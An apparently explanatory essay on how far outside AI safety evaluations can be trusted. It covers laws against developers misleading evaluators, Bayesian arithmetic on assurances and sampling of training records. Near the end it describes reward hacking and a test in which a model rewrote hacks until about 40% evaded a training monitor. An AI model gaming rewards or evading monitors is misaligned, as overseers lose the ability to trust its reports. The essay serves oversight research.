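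The ban isn't limited to published statements or statements to officials, so a false answer on METR's checklist could break it. It is harder to tell whether such an answer is about catastrophic risk or its management, as the ban requires. "We never penalised the model for its reasoning" probably is, if the developer said it to help an evaluator judge whether the model could be hiding dangerous intentions. "This is the final checkpoint" is more doubtful. No court seems to have ruled on either point yet.

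The exception for false statements applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If an engineer could easily have checked the training logs, a casual "don't think so" about training on the model's reasoning may be sincere but not reasonable. A company that searched its logs properly and missed an obscure software error would have a much better excuse. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to record how they arrived at each answer, and evaluators should want to see that record.

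The penalty is modest, and under section 22757.15 of the same code it applies only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers are still subject to the ban. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while considering the bill.

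New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a false statement made this month doesn't break it. The amendment matters for private answers because an earlier version, as The National Law Review described it, barred developers from knowingly making false statements in documents produced under the Act. An email to an evaluator probably wouldn't have counted as such a document.

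The amended ban applies to every frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers also must not misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and Davis Polk notes that this rule has the same good-faith exception as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment cut the top fines from $10 million and $30 million to the figures in the table. The same firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that private citizens can't sue under the Act.

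California and New York both considered mandatory audits and dropped them. A bill analysis from the California Legislature records the removal of a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the New York Act that required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the auditor's report. The final Act has no such requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

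California still requires a large developer to publish its approach to using outside assessors and, for each new frontier model, how far outside evaluators were involved. It could comply by reporting that none were. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can use the developer's report to find out whether any unpublished evaluations took place.

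### The European Union

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, on grounds that include giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks about a model. The maximum fine is far higher than in the American states. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, so the Commission cannot fine a careful company for an honest mistake.

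The main text on outside assessment is the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Kahn (2026) points out in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the Code requires developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access. Under the Code, developers should also use independent evaluators before releasing such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Developers that sign the Code also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find.

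These terms help evaluators test more, but they set no separate penalty for misinforming them. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and lying to them would probably count as lying to the Commission. Evaluators chosen by the developer do not have that protection.

The Act does protect one kind of private assessor, the *notified body*, which is a certifier that a government has authorised to check products under European law. TÜV Rheinland was acting as one when it certified PIP's quality system. Under Article 99, a company that gives a notified body false information in reply to a request can be fined, just as if it had misled an official. This is the clearest example in AI law of a penalty for misleading a private assessor.

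However, it will apply to few AI companies. For lending, the Act lets the maker assess its own system, although Kahn writes that AI systems for high-risk uses such as underwriting loans must pass an external assessment. Assessment by a notified body is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside certification. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. None of these rules requires a frontier developer to answer truthfully when METR asks how it trained a chatbot.

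### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the FTC Act bars deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. This standard is stricter than SB 53's, but a first offence usually leads to an order to stop, and the company risks fines of more than $50,000 per violation only if it breaks the order.

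The FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

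An FTC investigation can force a company to produce internal records that no evaluator has the power to demand, even without a finding of wrongdoing. Those records might show that the company told an evaluator something false. But nobody should count on this, because the FTC is looking for harm to consumers, and its staff may have no reason to compare the company's records with its answers to a METR questionnaire.

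The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force on AI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. He is therefore investigating companies while working with them on a voluntary scheme. That could make the FTC more lenient toward companies that cooperate, or make the companies take their promises more seriously.

### The auditors promised for 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says each company should have four layers of control: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent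 directors that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) used the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of its terms.

The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

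The published commitments don't specify what the auditors may accept without checking. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring a firm to read its policies and interview its managers, which would be closer to a compilation than to an audit. The commitments also don't specify who may choose the auditor's tests, and they don't require the auditor to publish anything.

The auditor's task is also unclear. In the accord, it is to assess whether controls work, while in the December statement it is to "monitor model safety", a much larger job. The deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so some auditors may start work before they have definite standards to audit against. Anyone who reads next year that a company "has an external safety auditor" would do well to ask to see the auditor's terms of engagement.

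The announcement could still have some legal force. If a large developer falsely claimed to have hired a safety auditor, the claim would probably count under SB 53 as a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, and it might also deceive consumers. A company that makes no announcement avoids both problems.

### A lie told in private

Suppose the developer in the invented case lies to its evaluator, saying it never punished the model for its reasoning, and the evaluator publishes a report that relies on this answer. In California, the developer has arguably broken SB 53, but the Attorney General would have to learn of the answer, which was given privately and may be covered by a confidentiality agreement. New York's position should be similar from January. In the EU, the developer has probably broken no rule against false statements, because it did not lie to the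 Commission or a notified body.

The developer's position becomes worse if it repeats the evaluator's conclusion. If it writes in its system card that an independent evaluator found the model low-risk, it has made a public statement about risk while knowing that the basis for it was false. If it sends the report to the Commission as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, it may have misled the Commission too. So a reader should check whether the developer has repeated the evaluator's conclusion in its own documents.

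The FTC might be able to act against a developer even if only the evaluator publishes the developer's false answer. In 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FTC's action against a manufacturer whose underwear labels suggested wool when much of the cloth was cotton. Shopkeepers knew what the labels meant, but their customers didn't, and the manufacturer was responsible for giving shopkeepers the means to deceive them. A developer that gives an evaluator a false answer, expecting consumers to read the result, does something similar. This argument is untested for AI evaluations, and it would fail if the report didn't affect what consumers chose.

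Other areas of law treat such a lie much more directly. Knowingly telling a federal agency a material lie about a matter within its authority is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A false answer is therefore far riskier for a developer when the person asking works for the government. American securities rules also bar directors and officers of listed companies from misleading the company's auditors. No American AI law specifically bars a developer from misleading its safety evaluator, although evaluators depend on developers' answers more than auditors are allowed to depend on management's.

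### What an unpaid evaluator owes its readers

An evaluator that takes no money from the developer may still have signed a contract that binds it to secrecy, and readers aren't party to that contract. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers, not evaluators, and the FTC generally has no authority over genuine nonprofits. So an evaluator like METR has very few legal duties to the public beyond not committing fraud.

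METR warned that its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was not robust formal oversight, but called the work an excellent step forward. It argued for trying out how evaluations should work without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship.

A disclaimer can't settle METR's obligations to its readers, though, because people will use a published evaluation to judge a model regardless of the footnote, and METR publishes partly for that purpose. At a minimum, METR should tell them truthfully what it checked, what it was told, and who could stop it from publishing. It mostly does, but less fully for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

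An evaluator that discovers a serious false statement after signing a confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn its readers. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer, not outside evaluators. Federal trade-secret law protects an individual who reports a suspected violation to a government official in confidence, so the evaluator could probably tell the Attorney General, but readers would learn nothing until the state acted. An evaluator that keeps quiet in public should at least refuse to let the developer keep quoting its old conclusion, if the contract allows that.

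### Should evaluators need a licence?

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the developers' models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, which current American AI law doesn't require.

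Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would not need a licence. They could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) contrasts this with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that provides for standards and licensing. If the government went to court to block a model under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the evaluator.

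The draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This could remove the two American AI rules most likely to cover a lie to an evaluator, unless Congress wrote an equivalent ban on false statements into the federal law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company would revise the wording. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. Anthropic may therefore accept some standards, though its draft contained none.

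The main argument for licensing, which Hashim quotes from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, is that unlicensed auditors can be expected to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". A nonprofit like METR, which doesn't sell audits to developers, has little reason to compete this way. But the accord gives six very rich companies until the end of December 2026 to hire an auditor, and commercial firms will want the work. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company, which makes a lax one more dangerous.

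Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation scheme, backed by a supervisory body whose standards would need government approval. They would also standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry, and require auditors to disclose financial ties to developers.

Licensing has a poor record of preventing the worst failures. EY was a licensed auditor when it approved Wirecard's accounts, and TÜV Rheinland was an authorised certifier when it approved PIP. A licence can make readers less careful, because they assume the regulator has already judged the evaluator. Licensing also requires a regulator to know what a competent evaluation looks like, and METR's main test of software skills no longer gives reliable results for the newest models. Rules written around that test would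 have been out of date within a year or so. A demanding licence might also exclude small groups when there are already too few evaluators. Kahn reports that few people have the right mix of skills and that AI companies often hire them away.

These are good reasons not to license an evaluator's methods, but weaker reasons not to license its conduct. A regulator doesn't need to know the best test for deception to require an evaluator to disclose who paid it, list the statements it took on trust, and keep its working papers. These rules wouldn't go out of date with each new model. Licensing also lets the regulator punish misconduct by withdrawing the licence. After Wirecard, Germany's audit regulator barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain other important clients. The ban came too late for Wirecard's investors, but it gave other auditors a reason to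 check a client's cash balances directly with its bank.

Making evaluators liable would encourage careful work but could drive away unpaid evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest a *safe harbour* that would legally protect evaluators who act in good faith and follow established best practice, while still leaving victims someone to sue. But AI evaluation has hardly any established best practice. Until it does, a court would have to decide case by case whether an evaluator deserved protection, and the legal fees could bankrupt a small nonprofit even if it won.

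Licensing evaluators or making them liable would do little about a developer that lies well. Congress could address this more easily by making it unlawful for a developer to mislead an evaluator, as the EU has done for notified bodies. The rule would need an exception for honest mistakes that the developer promptly corrects, or companies might answer fewer questions.

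## Calculating how much the assurance should change a belief

A rough probability helps a holder who has filled in the premise table decide whether to act. The assurance doesn't give one directly, because its conclusion holds only if the developer's statement is true.

The overall chance of safety is a weighted average. Multiply the chance that the system is safe if the statement is true by the chance that the statement is true. Then do the same for the case where the statement is false, and add the two results. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

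P(safe | assurance) = P(safe | representation true) × P(true | assurance) + P(safe | representation false) × P(false | assurance)

The assurer's own tests mostly determine the first number, P(safe | representation true). The chance that the representation is true, P(true | assurance), depends on how the assurer checked it. If the assurer accepted it without checking, the assurance gives the holder no new information about it, so P(true | assurance) equals the holder's *prior*, the trust they already had in the developer.

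*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific reports about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The correction would hardly matter if the report had put the risk at 10%. The paper considers honest errors in theories, models and calculations and leaves fraud aside, but someone relying on a developer's word has to consider fraud too.

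### One invented example

Suppose a holder thinks the statement "we never trained on the model's reasoning" has a 0.90 chance of being true. The system is safe with probability 0.99 if it is true and 0.70 if it is false. With no check, the chance of safety is

(0.99 × 0.90) + (0.70 × 0.10) = 0.891 + 0.070 = 0.961.

The remaining risk is 3.9%, nearly four times the 1% that a reader would infer by taking the statement for granted.

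Suppose 1,000 developers make this statement, 900 of them truthfully. A check that catches half the false statements and never rejects a true one removes 50 of the 100 false ones. Of the 950 that pass, 900 (94.7%) are true, and the risk falls to 2.5%. A check that catches nine in ten false statements leaves 10 among the 910 that pass, and the risk falls to 1.3%. False alarms make a check less useful. If the first check also rejected a tenth of the true statements, the risk after a pass would be 2.7% instead of 2.5%.

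No check on this statement can bring the risk below 1%, because the evaluator's tests could miss a danger even if the developer told the truth. In this example, the risk is 1% plus 29 percentage points times the chance that the statement is false. The 29 points are the difference between the probability that the system is safe if the statement is true (0.99) and if it is false (0.70), so they measure how much the assurance depends on this premise. If the second probability were 0.95, the risk with no check would be only 1.4%, and the holder should spend the effort on checking another premise.

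### When a check is worth paying for

The same calculation with other priors gives these risks:

| Prior trust in the statement | No check | Check catches half | Check catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.70 | 9.7% | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.50 | 15.5% | 10.7% | 3.6% |

A holder who will use the system only if the risk is below 3% would go ahead without a check at a prior of 0.99. At 0.90, either check would change a refusal to an acceptance. At 0.70 only the better check would, and at 0.50 neither would. The better check can change the decision this way only if the prior is between about 0.57 and 0.93. Below that range, the holder should either refuse without running it or find a much stronger check.

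Another holder might plan to use the system anyway and want to know whether a check would save money. Suppose an unsafe system would cost this holder $100 million. At a prior of 0.90, the better check catches a false statement 9% of the time, and 30% of the systems it catches would have been unsafe. It therefore avoids a 2.7% chance of the loss, which is worth $2.7 million. At a prior of 0.99 the same check is worth only $270,000. If it costs $1 million, the holder should buy it in the first case and not in the second. (This leaves out the cost of turning away systems that would have been fine.)

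### Ten premises from one developer

An assurance usually depends on more than one premise. METR's 2025 checklist for Anthropic had ten assumptions. If ten premises are independent and each is true with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If having at least one false premise lowers the chance of safety from 0.99 to 0.70, the overall risk is 12.6%. Verifying five of the ten beyond doubt raises the chance that all hold to 0.77. To be 95% confident in the whole set without verifying any, someone would need to be 99.5% sure of each premise.

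But the ten answers aren't independent if they all came from one developer. The same person may have filled in the whole questionnaire, from the same poor records or with the same wish to please.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer is careful, so that each answer is true with probability 0.99, and a 10% chance that it is careless, so that each answer is true with probability 0.59. Each answer still has a 0.95 chance of being true overall. But the chance that all ten are true is about 0.81, compared with 0.60 if the answers were independent, because false answers tend to occur together when the developer is careless.

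This helps only when the conclusion needs every premise. Evaluators often use one premise as a backup for another, so that the conclusion fails only if both are false. With two independent premises at 0.95, both are false once in 400 cases. With the careful-or-careless developer, both are false about once in 60, nearly seven times as often. So a holder who multiplies the probabilities as though the premises were independent will be too pessimistic when the conclusion needs every premise and too optimistic when one premise backs up another.

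If the evaluator finds that one of the ten answers is false, the chance that this developer is careless rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that any other given answer is true drops from 95% to 66%. An evaluator who corrects only that error will therefore be too confident in the other nine answers.

### A second assurer who repeats the first

A holder may have two assurances that both contain the same statement by the developer. To test whether two are better than one, it helps to restate the formula's treatment of evidence as a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

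In the example, the odds that the statement is true start at 9 to 1. All true statements and half the false ones pass the first check, so the ratio for a pass is 1 divided by 0.5, which is 2. This raises the odds to 18 to 1, which is the same 94.7% probability as before. If an assurer accepts every statement, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used likelihood ratios to ask how a layperson should treat several experts who agree. If X and Y both believe a claim, the ratio for the pair is

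[P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | X does, and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X does, and it is false)].

If Y is just as likely to follow X when the claim is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. This holds even if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the rate doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" and gives the examples of a guru's devoted followers and people who pass on a rumour.

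If the developer is X, every evaluator or regulator who takes its word is a Y. The odds stay at 9 to 1 however many of them repeat the developer's claim that it never trained on the model's reasoning. Any tests they run themselves are evidence about the model, but not about its training.

Assurances can also be redundant when no assurer has copied another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Their unanimous verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's, even if they all discovered the method separately. Similarly, two evaluators who run the same public benchmark and interpret its results in the same way provide little more evidence than one, even if they have never spoken.

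The second assurer might have refused to work with a developer it found doubtful, in which case its decision to work with this one is evidence. Barnett discusses a version of this from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a student called Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If Chad would have copied only from someone he judged reliable, an onlooker who learns that he copied Beth can infer that he thought well of her. If he also double-checks the answer, with a 50% chance of catching any mistake, his agreement is stronger evidence. But if he never changes an answer after double-checking it, his agreement is worth nothing, however hard he appears to work.

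Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues more broadly that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The case for the second assurer doesn't depend on this broader objection, because Goldman himself accepts that Y's agreement counts if Y heard X's reasons, looked for objections X hadn't considered, and would have disagreed if one had succeeded. The remaining question is factual, and it is whether the second assurer would really have disagreed in that case.

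Even if an evaluator really is willing to refuse developers, that may add little to the assurance. Suppose it turns away 20% of developers whose statements are false and 5% of those whose statements are true. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.2. It raises the chance that the statement is true from 90% to 91% and lowers the risk in the example from 3.9% to 3.5%. A holder who wants to claim this benefit should ask the evaluator how many developers it has turned away over doubts about their answers, because there is little to claim if the number is zero.

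### A seal that counted against its holder

A likelihood ratio can also be below 1, which means the assurance should *lower* the reader's trust. TRUSTe, an organisation that sold privacy seals to websites, is a measured example. Sites put the seal on their registration and checkout pages to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe relied primarily on applicants' self-assessments and charged certified sites up to $7,999 a year.

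Edelman took about half a million of the web's most popular sites and compared those with the seal to those without it. He judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated tests for bad behaviour. For example, SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed sites' programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

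| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Share not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

The likelihood ratio comes from reading down the columns. Of the 516,183 trustworthy sites, 874 had the seal, or 0.17%. Of the 13,198 untrustworthy sites, 50 had it, or 0.38%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 0.45. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 before checking for a seal, and about 17 to 1 if it had one. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but seeing the seal should have made a visitor less confident, not more.

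Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*, in which the sites with the most to hide gain the most from looking honest, so they apply in disproportionate numbers and pass a light check. The timing is consistent with this, since none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behavior.

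One possible objection is that sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and may also be more likely to want a seal. When Edelman looked only at such sites, the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness, though less strongly. He disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A better defence of TRUSTe is that SiteAdvisor was measuring something else. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's privacy rules. But visitors seem to have treated the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, so the difference between what it covered and what they took it to mean was part of the problem.

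When Edelman first circulated the findings, TRUSTe (2006) rejected them, replying that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had needed to change something first. A refusal rate isn't enough to support this argument from willingness to refuse. If TRUSTe had turned away applicants at random, visitors could have learned nothing from the refusals. If it had turned away mostly bad ones, the applicants as a group must have been even worse than the sites that got through.

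A competing seal, BBBOnLine's, involved a more detailed evaluation of each applicant, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favour of a site with the seal being trustworthy. However, the estimate rests on only three bad sites, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that the seal was evidence against trustworthiness. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

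In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe's website promised that it recertified every company each year, but according to the complaint it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The complaint didn't address how the certified sites behaved, so it doesn't confirm Edelman's figures. But if a careful visitor had used TRUSTe's description of its own process to estimate how many bad sites the annual check would catch, the estimate would have rested on a false premise.

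The weight of an AI assurance also depends on which developers seek it. If nearly all the leading ones do, a reader can infer little about a developer from its decision to apply. If the assurance is optional, quick to get and good for sales, the reader should consider whether the developers with the weakest safety work have the most reason to want it.

### How many training episodes to read

An assurer with access to the training records can replace some of this guesswork with a sample. Suppose the developer says that the grader never saw the model's reasoning, and the assurer reads a random sample of *n* training episodes to check. If the grader did see the reasoning in a share *p* of all episodes, the chance that the sample contains no such episode is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shares in the table are close to the shares affected by the errors that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed.

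| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 episodes reveal it | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Above 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

For rare faults, the number of episodes someone needs to read is roughly three divided by the share of episodes with the fault. If the fault occurs in one in 10,000 episodes, that means reading about 30,000. At five minutes each, this would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person, so only a program could realistically do it.

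The arithmetic assumes that the sample is random and that the reader recognises the fault. Redwood Research estimated that 100 samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, provided someone had told the inspector that keeping the reasoning from the grader was a goal. A developer that has not yet trained a full model may also lack a representative set of episodes to sample.

Faults also cluster in particular kinds of task. Anthropic reported that its 8% error was confined to operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. An assurer who sampled only programming tasks could have read any number of episodes without finding it. Clustering also weakens a sample of ten episodes from each of ten training environments. If the fault affects every episode in some environments and none in the rest, the 100 episodes provide only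 ten independent chances to find it, and the probability of catching an 8% fault drops to 57%.

Clustering can help an assurer who knows where to look. Redwood suggests focusing some of the auditing on the parts of training that most influence the finished model, such as the end, where Anthropic's smaller error occurred.

A sample's result can go directly into the formula. Suppose the earlier holder, who thinks there is a 10% chance that the statement is false, splits that chance evenly between a fault in 8% of episodes and a fault in 0.01%. A clean sample of 100 almost rules out the common fault but barely changes the chance of the rare one. The sample therefore catches half of false statements, and the risk falls from 3.9% to 2.5%. The true figure is probably lower, since the rare fault should usually do less damage.

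### Where the numbers can mislead

Nobody measured the 0.90, the 0.99 or the 0.70. A holder can improve on a pure guess by considering the developer's record, who gave the answer, and whether a false answer would harm the developer, but there is very little data. At least one of Anthropic's answers to METR's ten-item checklist needed correcting, which is compatible with a prior of 0.90 and with many others. It makes sense to run the calculation with both a generous prior and a harsh one. If both lead to the same decision, the exact figure doesn't matter; otherwise, the prior is the premise that most needs checking.

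Deliberate concealment distorts the calculation more, because the simple version treats all false statements alike. Suppose the 10% chance that the statement is false consists of 8 points for honest mistakes and 2 points for lies, and the system is still safe with probability 0.80 if the statement is a mistake but only 0.30 if it is a lie. The average is still 0.70, so the risk with no check is still 3.9%. A check that catches nine in ten mistakes but no lies would catch 72% of false statements, which in the simple version would reduce the risk to 1.9%. The actual risk is 2.7%, because most of the false statements the check misses are lies, which carry a higher risk than mistakes.

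Catch rates measured on ordinary faults can therefore give false comfort. Anthropic tested its training monitor on examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. Anthropic then had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had reliably caught. The model had up to 50 attempts at each hack and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of these hacks dropped below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard for its own purposes because it doesn't train models against the monitor. But the test is closer to the right one for someone worried about a developer that wants to deceive, because a developer that knows how the assurer checks can revise its story as many times as necessary.

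The formula also has only one "unsafe" outcome, but the harm could range from an embarrassing chatbot to a great many deaths. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same chance of a house fire doesn't. When little is at stake, a holder could reasonably accept the 3.9% in the example and skip the check. When even 1% is too much, even thorough verification of the developer's statement won't be enough. The holder would need separate evidence about the model that could still be right if the evaluator's tests were wrong.

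## Obtaining an assurance that deserves more weight

The best time to improve an assurance is before the assurer agrees to write it. The developer still wants the report then, so it is more likely to give access to its records or attribute its answers to a named person. The table lists the steps in order for whoever commissions or drafts the assurance. The costs are rough guesses for evaluating one model.

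| Step | Rough cost | What it catches | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank the premises | A day | Effort wasted on harmless facts | Keep a premise off the list |
| 2. Get specific, signed statements | Several days for engineers and lawyers | Guesses and forgotten exceptions | Lie, or define a word narrowly |
| 3. Agree terms of access and publication | Weeks of negotiation | Buried findings | Hint that future access depends on the result |
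| 4. Inspect records | Weeks of an expert's time | Answers nobody at the company had checked | Alter or withhold records |
| 5. Draw random samples | A day, plus the reading | Hand-picked examples | Leave episodes off the list |
| 6. Ask outsiders to confirm facts | A few letters | Large undeclared training runs | Keep the run small |
| 7. Interview staff | About a week | An official account the engineers don't recognise | Coach or frighten them |
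| 8. Check the model's identity | Under a day if the weights are public, far more if not | A substituted model | Change the software around the model |
| 9. Renew the statements and correct the report | Hours, if nothing has changed | Statements that have expired | Call a change minor |

Steps 1, 2 and 9 are the ones to keep on a small budget. They need no special access, and a precise question was enough to get Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure on Opus 4.

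### Before the work starts

The chance that a premise is false, multiplied by how much the risk would rise if it were, shows how high a priority it is to check. In the invented example, the statement about training had a 10% chance of being false, which would raise the risk by 29 percentage points, so it contributes 2.9 points. If there is also a 2% chance that the developer releases a different model from the one tested, and this would add 20 points, that possibility contributes only 0.4 points. Checking the training records therefore comes first, although an hour spent confirming that the released model is the one tested is still worthwhile.

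Next, the drafter rewrites each important statement so that somebody could later show it to be false. The details here are invented:

| What the developer offered | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| "We didn't train on the reasoning." | "From 3 March to 20 June, graders received the model's reasoning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. R. Osei searched the logs of all 41 training environments on 24 June." |
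| "The evaluator had our best tools." | "Our own highest score on these 200 tasks is 31%. We attach a list of every run." |
| "We know of nothing that contradicts the results." | "Each of the nine people who ran internal tests has told us in writing whether any result conflicts." |

A named officer should sign the statement. An officer such as a vice-president won't know most of its contents first-hand, so the statement should also name the engineer who did the search, and the officer should confirm having seen the results. Signing gives one senior person a reason to ask awkward questions before the document goes out.

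Even the rewritten statement about training is incomplete, because developers also train models to imitate selected examples. A developer that discarded every example with suspicious reasoning could teach a model to write clean reasoning without a grader seeing any of it. The drafter should ask separately whether the developer filtered examples this way.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a real agreement on access and publication that others can learn from. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is studying how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. From early December, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides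 whether to provide it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies the devices and approves the individual staff.

The term most worth copying is that Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. The worst term is that it can't publish results about internal-only models. If the most alarming behaviour turned up in one of those models, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which gets the unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public.

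Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An assurer that can get only one concession on publication should probably ask for this one, because readers can then give the report less weight for whatever else the developer refused.

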